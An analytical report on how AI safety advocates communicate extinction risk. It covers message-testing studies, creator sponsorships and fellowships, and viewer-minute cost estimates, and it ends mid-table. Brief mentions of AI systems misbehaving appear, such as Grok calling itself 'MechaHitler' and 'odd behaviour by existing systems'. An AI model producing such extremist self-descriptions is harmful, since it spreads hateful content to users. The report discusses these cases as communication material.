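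Some of the preprint's own examples count against this explanation. It cites search data as evidence that the public responded strongly to news of teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots. It also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy. A footnote explains that in 1983 many people remembered bombed cities, so the danger did not seem remote. This is plausible, but it suggests people turn away from extinction by AI because it is abstract, and can face death when it is familiar.

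Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every four months is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three, but most people guess far too low. Psychologists have known about this bias for decades, and it affects even educated people who have heard of it. It could well make a scenario such as AI 2027 seem absurd, because that scenario depends on AI systems speeding up their own improvement.

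But the bias affects beliefs about when AI will become dangerous more than beliefs about whether it could. It also does not explain why the topic of jobs did so well. Much of the fear about work concerns what AI will do in a few years, and American unemployment was only 4.2 per cent when Seismic's team was writing, so people who struggle to imagine rapid progress should discount that threat too. Some sceptics may disagree with the forecast, as many experts do, and a lesson on compound growth would not address their objection.

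The preprint's remaining explanation is that people can't connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. It cites the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. That effect concerns memory, so it doesn't by itself show that personal messages make people act.

The idea behind it has more support than the other two, but the evidence supports concrete stories more than personal ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a comparison of several stories about harm from AI. Readers found the one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI the most compelling, although it was fictional, the others came from news reports, and very few of those readers can have had any experience of nerve agents.

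Seismic's test also suggests this. People without children ranked messages about children second, and people over 65 with grown-up children responded to them especially strongly. The preprint also describes 20 groups of people across five countries, which statistical software identified from similar answers to 15 questions. People in one group, called World Guardians, tend not to think their own jobs are at risk, but they are nearly twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They also vote and sign petitions often. A message about somebody else's children may work better for them than one about themselves.

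Climate research also gives reason to doubt that personal information is enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many ways to change behaviour and found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not motivate them to act. A message can therefore be entirely about the viewer and still have no effect, although a carbon footprint shows how someone contributes to a problem, while AI safety advocates want to show how a problem might affect them.

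### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think extinction messages, even persuasive ones, distract from harms that AI already causes and so benefit the companies responsible. If the critics are right, advocates who want allies among people affected by those harms would have to be very careful about mentioning extinction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, mostly with Americans but with 1,500 British participants in the second. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style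 of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk slightly raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. This is stronger evidence that extinction messages change beliefs at all than most of the before-and-after studies provide, because the control group answered the same questions without reading anything.

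The effects on present harms were inconsistent:

| What participants rated about present harms | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| How likely they are (ten-point scale) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| How large their impact would be (ten-point scale) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

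Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It came from the second experiment and did not reappear in the third, which had 4,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will seem to show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for a reliable result. Overall, the evidence is against a large distraction effect, at least among people who have just read some headlines.

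In every experiment, participants worried more about present harms than about existential risk. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since extinction is worse than almost anything else. But they thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than present harms, and that such a catastrophe was less likely. This suggests that many people reject the extinction message because they find it improbable. If so, campaigners need to give better reasons to believe it, and making it more frightening may not help.

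Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals, but some of the critics' concerns are about institutions. A government can neglect discrimination even if its citizens are no less worried about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding, regulators' attention, or which experts officials listen to.

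AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that this happened in Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of AI companies had signed. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that large companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

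The order of events does not show that the warning caused the retreat, because companies had other ways to lobby her. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk brought in money, critics would still need to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. Their argument is strongest when executives use distant dangers to ask for self-regulation. Advocates can reduce the risk of their warnings being used this way by calling for a specific law.

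Advocates who favour plain speech have the opposite worry, that talk of jobs and children will draw attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi do not discuss this, but one of their groups read only about present harms, so researchers may be able to examine this concern with the published data.

### Fear, action and hopelessness

Campaigners also have to decide how frightening to be, whatever theme they choose. A speaker can describe extinction calmly, and a video about children and chatbots can terrify parents.

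Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. According to a common account, the extended parallel process model, people first judge whether a danger is serious and could affect them, then whether they can do anything that would work. If both are true, they tend to act. If they believe in the danger but see no way to reduce it, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Frightening messages generally work better when they include something effective to do, and when they call for a single act, such as a screening test, rather than a lasting change of habit.

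This is a particular problem for AI risk because a frightened smoker can stop smoking, but a viewer frightened of superintelligence can't stop it alone. They can write to a representative, which helps only if many others do too and governments then act. A video that spends 40 minutes on the danger and ten seconds on the remedy gives viewers reason to feel hopeless. Sherman seems to agree. He told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

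A climate experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries shows how alarm can help with one outcome and not another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways to encourage climate action that behavioural science experts had proposed. One aimed to provoke negative emotions, and others stressed scientific agreement or made climate change feel closer. A control group read a passage of literature.

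Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for policies, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task, searching rows of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

Evoking negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other method. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100. In the main analysis, however, none of the 11 methods clearly increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it, including these three.

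Participants may have lost patience with the task rather than been put off by fear, because the methods that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five methods increased tree planting, including information about scientific agreement but not negative emotion. Some methods still reduced it. This analysis is tentative because the researchers ran it after seeing the main result.

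These results may not apply to AI. The participants already believed strongly in climate change, averaging about 86 points out of 100, while many people have barely thought about extinction by AI. An alarming message may therefore change beliefs about AI more than it did about climate. Searching for numbers is also very different from signing a petition or calling a politician, because it is unrelated to the feelings the message produced and takes more patience than courage.

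The more general finding, that a message people want to share may not get them to do something harder, probably does carry over. An alarming video about AI could spread widely but leave people less willing to act, and a campaigner who saw only the shares would think it had succeeded.

Anger may move people to act more than fear does. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. People were also more likely to act when a harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. This would help explain why data centres mobilise people, since residents can blame a company for their electricity bills. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a video that angers viewers will make them act. People who are already inclined to campaign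 may also get angry more easily.

Anger also carries risks that surveys don't measure. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement in 2025 and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Transformer reports that he regretted the wording and said he meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down. He could have explained himself on the podcast where he made the remark, but people who saw the clips heard only the worst sentence.

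A message can be forceful without being frightening or angry. *Tell don’t ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some of the advertisements urged people to come to local climate events and others politely invited them, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). As its title suggests, *Tell don’t ask* favours the firmer wording. Creators have also tried a lighter approach, and some practised humour at a camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. AI safety groups could use the Facebook trial's design to compare frightening, angry and funny versions of one advertisement, and count how many people in each group went on to contact a representative.

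## Who delivers the message: experts, campaign groups and creators

An advocacy group can publish a message under its own name, ask an expert to deliver it, or pay a creator who already has an audience. The choice of speaker affects how many people see the message, because feeds tend to show people accounts they already watch. It may also affect whether viewers believe the message.

### An existing audience

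ControlAI has used its own YouTube channel and other people's, with very different results. The table also includes a video by 80,000 Hours for comparison.

| Route | Views |
|---|---|
| All the videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One collaboration that ControlAI paid for | 1.6 million |
| An episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million |
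| AI in Context's video on AI 2027, on 80,000 Hours' own channel | Over 10 million |

The paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's channel. View counts don't measure persuasion, though, and many SciShow viewers would probably have watched an episode on almost any subject. ControlAI also had reason to tell a newspaper about its biggest successes, so a typical collaboration may draw far fewer views.

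The AI in Context video shows that a group can attract millions of people to its own channel by making something strangers want to watch. Few groups have managed this, whereas a group that pays a creator gets an audience immediately.

Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* reports that 21 per cent of American adults regularly got news from influencers in 2025, meaning people with a large following who often post about news or about political or social issues. The share was 38 per cent among adults under 30 and 8 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Of the people who regularly got news this way, 69 per cent said they mostly came across it by chance. This suits AI safety advocates because few people look for videos about the alignment problem.

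Broader questions produce higher numbers. The American Press Institute's *Influencers and alternative media* found that 57 per cent of Americans aged 13 and over, including 81 per cent of teenagers, get news from influencers or independent creators at least sometimes. These figures include news about entertainment and health, so they overstate the audience for politics. Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026) found that 58 per cent of adults called social media as a whole an important way to keep up with the news, up from 43 per cent in 2022.

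In Seismic's message test, people aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children, but this age group is the least likely to get news from influencers. Campaigners who want to reach them may do better with television, or with creators who post about topics other than news and so fall outside Pew's definition.

### Trust built over time

People do not trust influencers much as a group. The Associated Press' *Teens embrace social media and influencers for news but remain skeptical* (2026) reports that only 6 per cent of American adults and 12 per cent of teenagers have "a great deal of confidence" in information from them. But people follow particular influencers, and after months of watching someone talk to a camera they may feel that they know them. Researchers call this one-sided bond a parasocial relationship.

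*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such relationships can change political opinions. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and randomly assigned them to groups from August to December 2024, during and after the presidential election campaign. In three of the groups, each person received recommendations for five creators they did not already follow.

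| Group | What participants received | Share of the creators' videos that were political |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical | Creators who covered subjects such as food, fashion or history and occasionally explained a policy issue | 20% |
| Mostly political | Creators who covered news from a progressive viewpoint | 77% |
| Non-political | Creators of comedy, travel, music and similar videos | 10% |
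| Texts and emails | Progressive messages similar to those in the videos, every two weeks | None |
| Control | Nothing | None |

The mostly apolitical creators made most of their policy videos through a program called the Better Internet Initiative. It paid each creator to make about ten fact-checked videos in their own style over a year, on climate, democracy, the economy or health.

Neither recommendations alone nor an extra dollar for each creator followed got people to watch much. The main results come from participants who could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes on the videos, and who reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people watch a creator for months, but it offers little guidance on how campaigners could get them to do so.

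Just before the election, participants who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who followed non-political creators, by a little over 0.1 standard deviations. This difference is small, but slightly larger than the effect other researchers found when they paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The difference from the control group was too small to be clear. Much of the gap came from followers of non-political creators becoming slightly more conservative, possibly because they spent more time on social media and saw more conservative posts there. By January, the gap in policy views had mostly disappeared.

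A test of behaviour in January gave stronger evidence. Participants chose which of ten charities and campaign groups should receive $100, knowing that the researchers would pay out 50 randomly selected choices. In the control group, 61 per cent chose at least one liberal cause. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among people who followed mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who followed mostly political ones. Texts and emails raised it by about 5 points. Creators may have done better because people trusted them, or because following five creators takes much more time than reading a fortnightly email.

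Chmel and colleagues found that the creators did not increase voting, protest or other political activity, or systematically change which issues people considered important. This is discouraging for AI safety advocates, who need voters to rank the issue higher and then act. Turnout was unusually high in 2024, which may have left less room for an effect. X's ranked feed did change users' priorities in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, but it changed much more of what people saw than five extra accounts could.

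Chmel and colleagues also conclude that mostly apolitical creators persuade more per political video, since they affected policy views about as much as political creators did while posting far fewer political videos. In January, participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more trustworthy by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. People may be more receptive to a political message from someone who rarely mentions politics.

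But dividing the effect by the number of videos assumes that each video matters equally, and a tenth video on one subject may add very little to the first nine. The researchers also asked about the same policy issues that the initiative had paid the mostly apolitical creators to explain, which gave those creators an advantage. Two of the five authors come from the initiative and helped design the study and interpret the results, but they could not see the data.

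These results suggest that AI safety groups should work with the same creator repeatedly. The experiment did not test single sponsored episodes, like the one on SciShow. A creator's long-standing followers may trust them more than the participants did, many of whom were paid to watch creators they had never heard of. But those followers have already absorbed much of what the creator thinks.

### Likeness and expertise

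Advocates often assume that people listen to others like themselves. If they are right, AI safety has a problem, because its best-known supporters are not much like the general public. Transformer describes the crowd at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white.

Janet Oganah, who took part in the Frame Fellowship, a training programme for creators, posts on TikTok as JatGPT and mainly discusses AI through work and jobs. She was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, many of them in the African diaspora. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

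Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple who have run conservative campaigns, try to bring Republicans, parents and faith leaders into the movement. They explained their approach in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, an interview with Shapira. A religious audience is probably more receptive to a pastor worried about AI than to a programmer who talks about building a god, but this is based on experienced campaigners' judgement rather than a test.

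Some survey evidence suggests that likeness between speaker and audience matters. Among people who regularly get news from influencers, 39 per cent told Pew Research Center that shared opinions or values were a major reason for doing so. More cited authenticity (49 per cent) or help in understanding current events (54 per cent). The experiment by Chmel and colleagues could not measure how much likeness matters, because it matched every participant to creators who suited their interests. Conservatives seemed to shift more than Democrats after following progressive creators, which suggests that a speaker need not share the viewer's politics, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

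Experts can attract viewers, but their authority doesn't always persuade people. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk feature Geoffrey Hinton or other well-known people. In the AI Impacts polls, however, the argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, and warnings from the heads of AI companies didn't move the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. These tests gave people a written or scripted account of what experts think. People may react differently to watching an expert explain the danger in person, as the Harvard audience did with Nate Soares.

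Experts who leave AI companies have added credibility because they have given something up. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Zvi argues that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. He also describes a sharp rise in politicians' interest after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. But Coxon resigned soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, so it is hard to tell how much of this interest was due to him and how much to news of the attack.

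Experts can also work with creators who already have an audience. The Ash Center's *Building Capacity to Use Social Media* (2026) encourages such partnerships for state and local election officials, who also have accurate information but few viewers. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, has done something similar for AI. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and features prominently in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

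### Training and funding creators

Since 2025, AI safety groups have started to train and fund creators as well as buy individual videos.

| Programme | Participants | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Frame Fellowship, first cohort | 11 creators from over 150 applicants, January to March 2026 | Spend 60% of their output on AI's effects on society |
| Frame Fellowship, second cohort | 14 creators, September to November 2026 | Make videos and other material about AI safety |
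| Plz Don't Kill Us | Nearly 60 creators, July 2026 | Post one short video a day on any subject |
| Future of Life Institute's media accelerator | 30 funded projects since 2025 | Develop content about AI safety |

Frame gives creators money, studio space and advice from people who already run AI safety channels. Its organisers report that the first cohort produced more than 260 posts and videos in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views. The average of about 27,000 views each is respectable for creators who were mostly new to the subject, but ControlAI got nearly a quarter as many views as the whole cohort from one paid collaboration. The organisers also say that many fellows at least doubled their audience. These larger audiences may matter more than the views if the fellows keep them.

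Frame also reports that 60 per cent of the 11 fellows, or six or seven people, later received funding, contracts or partnerships. The partners included ControlAI, Seismic and the Future of Life Institute, so this shows demand from advocacy groups rather than from the public.

The second cohort began on 7 September and is due to finish on 15 November. It includes more people with established media careers, such as a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist, and a video journalist who has worked for the BBC and CNN. Some fellows work directly with AI safety organisations. One is working with The Midas Project, a campaign group, on videos about whether AI companies can be held to account.

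Plz Don't Kill Us, a camp described in Transformer's article of the same name, took a much looser approach. Creators lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley, on condition that they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The video could be about anything, provided it was not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. If everyone had met it, the camp would have produced about 1,800 videos. Aella, a writer and sex worker, and Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven organised the camp.

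MIRI paid for part of the camp, even though it refuses to soften its own warnings about extinction. The organisers were mainly trying to help new creators build audiences that trust them. One organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, said they could call on these creators later if they needed to. Views in July are therefore a poor measure of the camp's value, which depends on whether some of the creators become popular and are willing to help when asked, and either could easily fail to happen.

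The Future of Life Institute funds creators without requiring them to move to California. According to its accelerator's application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The institute has reported how many projects it funded, but that number doesn't measure the projects' results.

Groups can also ask established creators to act together. On 3 October 2026, several YouTubers published videos asking viewers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI development. The Center for AI Safety, which supported the campaign, says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined. The number of people who saw the videos is much smaller, because many people subscribe to several of these channels and YouTube does not show every video to every subscriber. But the campaign had a clear call to action, which the training programmes often leave to each creator.

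### Too close to Silicon Valley

The video essayist CJ the X, a mentor at the Plz Don't Kill Us camp who has advised MIRI on communications, thinks AI safety advocates seem too close to Silicon Valley. CJ told Transformer that the camp's organisers warn about extinction but use AI more than anyone else CJ knows, and are "obsessed with it". Wyn, a creator at the camp, said people distrust Mark Zuckerberg because he talks like a robot, and that many AI safety people come across the same way.

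The camp's organisers responded by inviting outsiders and encouraging them to be themselves. They repeatedly told participants they did not have to mention AI. Fernandez said that without a lot of effort, a programme like this accidentally becomes an "indoctrination camp", because people imitate the mentors they want to impress. Keltan urged participants to do silly things. Wyn thought this filled a gap, since the people who understand AI are rarely "goofy and engaging".

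The results from Chmel and colleagues partly support this. Viewers trusted creators who seldom discussed politics, and a few policy videos from those creators seemed to have an effect. But each of those creators had a contract to make the videos. People who followed entirely non-political creators did not become more liberal, and before the election they moved slightly the other way. A funny creator may win a large and loyal audience, but that audience will not learn about AI risk from them unless they talk about AI.

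Other critics mean something more serious by "too close". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some colleagues still divide AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all the companies are in the same race. Many safety researchers do work for the companies, and two of the movement's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic.

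If viewers suspect that advocates are protecting a company, the advocates need to show that they will support laws that cost it money, because humour and better clothes will not remove that suspicion. The camp was in a weak position even on style because it took place in Berkeley, at a venue closely tied to the technology scene, and one of its mentors was the musician Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk.

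In-jokes can make the impression worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431*, on a blog popular with the same community, introduced the camp as the "short-form-video arm of our conspiracy". Regular readers would recognise the joke, but a stranger seeing a screenshot might not. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* takes its title from a question on the camp's application form, and reports that some people online called the project a cult. The free accommodation and $2,000 stipend also made people suspicious, and one person asked, "What's the catch?"

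Transformer's reporter later went to a party at the venue where guests queued to be waterboarded. Fernandez said the organisers learned of it only afterwards. Such stories may amuse the young audience the camp wanted, but they could make it harder for the Steinhausers to persuade a church group that AI safety is a cause for people like them.

### Control, disclosure and disagreement

A group that hires a creator gives up some control over what viewers hear. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that videos backed by AI safety groups do not always discuss the groups' worst fears. Some are about how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour by existing systems. A group could insist on a script, but viewers may then notice that the creator no longer sounds like themselves. Among people who regularly get news from influencers, 49 per cent say authenticity is a major reason they do so.

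The Better Internet Initiative offers a reasonable compromise. Its staff checked the videos they had paid for and gave creators feedback on accuracy, but let them choose the issue and speak in their own voice. They did not control the creators' other videos, except to forbid inaccurate information. An AI safety group could likewise correct a creator who claims that a model tried to murder a real person, but let the creator decide how worried to sound.

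Creators who suddenly take up a cause can also lose followers. Chmel and colleagues cite research on Instagram influencers whose loyal followers drifted away after the influencers became political at the start of the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Tyler Alterman, who attended Plz Don't Kill Us, told Transformer that if a pop star such as Ariana Grande abruptly began to campaign on AI safety, many of her fans would find it jarring. A musician who sings about AI taking her work would probably surprise fans less than one who reads out a statement about alignment.

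Viewers also have a right to know who paid for a video. In a survey by the American Press Institute, 51 per cent of people said it was extremely or very important that influencers are open about sponsored content, a higher share than for any other factor. Pew Research Center's *Social media influencers’ role in the CA gubernatorial race* describes concern that influencers in the United States have no legal duty to disclose payments from candidates, some of which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

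AI safety groups have good reason to disclose their payments anyway. They accuse powerful companies of secrecy, and opponents of regulation who also pay creators would gladly expose a hidden sponsorship. Labelling a sponsored episode is simple, but it is harder to know what a creator should say after a two-month programme that paid their costs. Even if no one paid for a particular video, viewers would probably still want to know about the programme, and a line in the creator's profile would tell them.

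A creator may also disagree with the sponsor. Hank Green made his paid episode for ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, although he leans towards thinking that AI will not kill us and called himself "a very optimistic person". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with guests such as Bernie Sanders and critics of AI companies' hype.

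The sponsorship may still have been worthwhile. Green took the subject to SciShow viewers who might never have looked for it, and his doubts could make him more credible when he says AI deserves attention. But followers who trust Green on science may also trust his judgement that extinction is unlikely. This risk is greater for a group that wants a ban than for one that wants to raise awareness, because he can hardly urge people to demand a ban on grounds he doubts.

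Groups could avoid the problem by hiring only creators who share their fears, such as Drew Spartz, but people who subscribe to a channel about AI risk have usually heard the argument already. With a sceptical creator, it makes more sense to agree on a narrower message that both sides believe, such as the need for independent safety tests, and leave the argument that AI could cause human extinction to someone who accepts it.

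## What attention costs, and how often viewers act

A group that pays creators, trains them or makes its own videos needs to know what it gets for the money. View counts are a crude measure because a glance at a clip and half an hour of a documentary can each count as one view. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a different unit in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform where AI safety videos are among the most popular projects, and Abramovitch distributes some of its grants. They wanted donors to be able to check and compare video projects, as donors can do with health charities through the evaluator GiveWell.

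### Viewer-minutes per dollar

A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen multiply a video's viewer-minutes by three weights:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divide the result by what the video cost.

| Weight | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qa, audience | How much it matters that these particular people watch | 1 for a random person anywhere in the world, usually between 1 and 10, and up to a billion if the only viewer is the American president |
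| Qf, fidelity | How well the video gets an important message across | 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years |
| Qm, alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the evaluator wants to spread | From −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match |

"Alignment" here means how well a video's message matches the rater's own priorities, not the alignment problem. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about winning support for a pause, would give a video about pausing a Qm of 0.5.

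Suppose a 20-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average. That makes about 667,000 viewer-minutes. Quality weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.75 multiply to 1.5, which raises the total to a million quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, it produced 200 of these minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch counts unpaid work at its market value, and subtracts whatever a channel earns from advertisements and sponsors. He found that good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. The best results came from channels that earn money, such as Drew Spartz's Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Abramovitch and Chen compare this with other ways to buy attention:

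| What the money buys | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150 to 300, with weights |
| Paying people the average world wage, about $6 an hour, to watch | 10 |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | About 8 |
| A 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl | About 8, or 24 with a weight of 3 for a mostly American audience |

The comparison favors the channels because their figure includes all the weights and the others mostly don't. On Abramovitch's first estimates, Miles's channel had produced about 32 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 32 per dollar, which is four times what YouTube advertising buys. Giving Miles's audience a weight of 12 raises that figure to about 380. Some adjustment is fair, because people who see an advertisement haven't chosen to watch it. But a donor who thinks each of Miles's viewers is worth three random people rather than twelve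 would calculate about 95 per dollar.

### Two videos by AI in Context

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for AI in Context's first two videos. By December 2025, people had watched the first, about AI 2027, for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million viewer-minutes. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, so each dollar produced about 525 viewer-minutes before any weighting. The second, about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and reached far fewer people.

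| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Published cost per hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per hour worked out from the totals | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |

The published cost per hour of viewing is right for the first video and a little low for the second. About $110,000 of each video's total is for staff time, and the team assumed, without asking anyone again, that the second video took the same 450 hours as the first. Abramovitch had heard a total of $126,000 for the first video, which would make it 9 cents per hour of viewing. A reader put the average view of the second video at about 13.5 minutes, but the published hours imply just over nine minutes. If the reader is right, the second video cost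 about 29 cents per hour of viewing. None of these changes would make it as cheap per hour as the first, which had more than three times as many views.

The cost per hour also depends on how many people happen to watch. 80,000 Hours expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With the same budget and average viewing time, that would have meant a cost of roughly $20 to $70 per hour watched. The video got nearly 200 times the upper estimate, but the team paid for it before knowing how well it would do. A funder who expects 11 cents an hour from the next creator is therefore likely to be disappointed.

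For comparison, a reader of an 80,000 Hours update divided the organisation's whole budget by the hours people spent with its content, and got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18 for 2024. The budget also pays for careers advice and a job board, so these figures include more than the cost of content. Part-way through 2025, engagement hours were already more than double the total for all of 2024, mainly because of the organisation's videos. Around the same time, it cut its spending on paid advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

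Whether this is good value depends on how much an hour of video is worth compared with an hour on the website. 80,000 Hours' guesses range from a three-hundredth to a third. At the lowest guess, 11 cents and 42 cents per hour of video become $33 and $126 per equivalent hour on the website. At the highest, they become 33 cents and $1.26. 80,000 Hours says that even at the lowest guess, video compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

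### Why the first video did better

The team guesses that the first video got more views because people shared it more, because it builds to an emotional ending while the second trails off, and because a channel's second video is less of a novelty. Links from outside YouTube brought 4 per cent of the first video's traffic and 1.1 per cent of the second's, which accounts for about 330,000 of the gap of over six million views. Sharing can explain most of the gap only if the early visitors also led YouTube to recommend the video to many others.

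The second video's title and thumbnail drew clicks more often than the first's, and those who clicked watched a larger share of the video. Hank Green told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but the team found no clear rise in views afterwards. The first video was promoted in a newsletter to 500,000 people, yet its click-through rate rose as YouTube found viewers beyond the newsletter's readers.

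According to 80,000 Hours' account of the launch, the team chose a story because it would give a wide audience a reason to watch before they knew or trusted the channel. The team thought a plain video on why AI might be an existential risk could depend more on trust the channel had not earned.

The team also puts a lot of work into each video's title and thumbnail. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them made after launch. The team starts with a few and lets YouTube show different ones to different people. The results settle after about six hours, but they often shift noticeably between the third hour and the sixth. The team then makes variations on whatever is working, or tries something quite different if nothing is. It usually changes the title at a different time, so that it can tell which change made the difference.

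At least two of the channel's three winning thumbnails were introduced after launch, so the designers could not have picked them in advance. When the team once tested thumbnails with paid advertisements before a launch, the results didn't match those after it. Large text and graphs have done well, while the presenter's face helps only sometimes. These lessons come from three videos on one channel, and the team stops some tests early when a thumbnail is doing badly, which makes it easier to mistake luck for a pattern. A creator with a few hundred views a day could not copy the method, because a six-hour test would reach too few people to compare thumbnails.

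By March 2026 the second video had passed three million views, and two new hires had doubled the video team's core staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). The organisation expanded the programme without good data on who watches or whether viewers behave differently afterwards, as it acknowledged in its December review. It wants viewers to act on what they learn but isn't sure what they should do.

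### Disputes over the weights and the data

Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, complained that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewer-minutes by a factor of ten. Abramovitch had asked him for minutes but got views, and estimated the rest from the clips' average length. Trazzi also objected to a cost of $24,000, because he had worked for only four weeks on a grant that paid $2,000 a week. With his own data and a cost of $8,000, he got 389 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. (He first called both figures quality-adjusted, but his later sums show that they are plain minutes.)

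Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. Abramovitch had counted everyone's unpaid time as a cost, since otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. That put Trazzi's cost at $26,000. Trazzi accepted this, and with all 13 weeks of viewing included, the figure came to 160.

The two still disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1, and Trazzi thought 1.0 was right.

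| TikTok clips | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Combined weight | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
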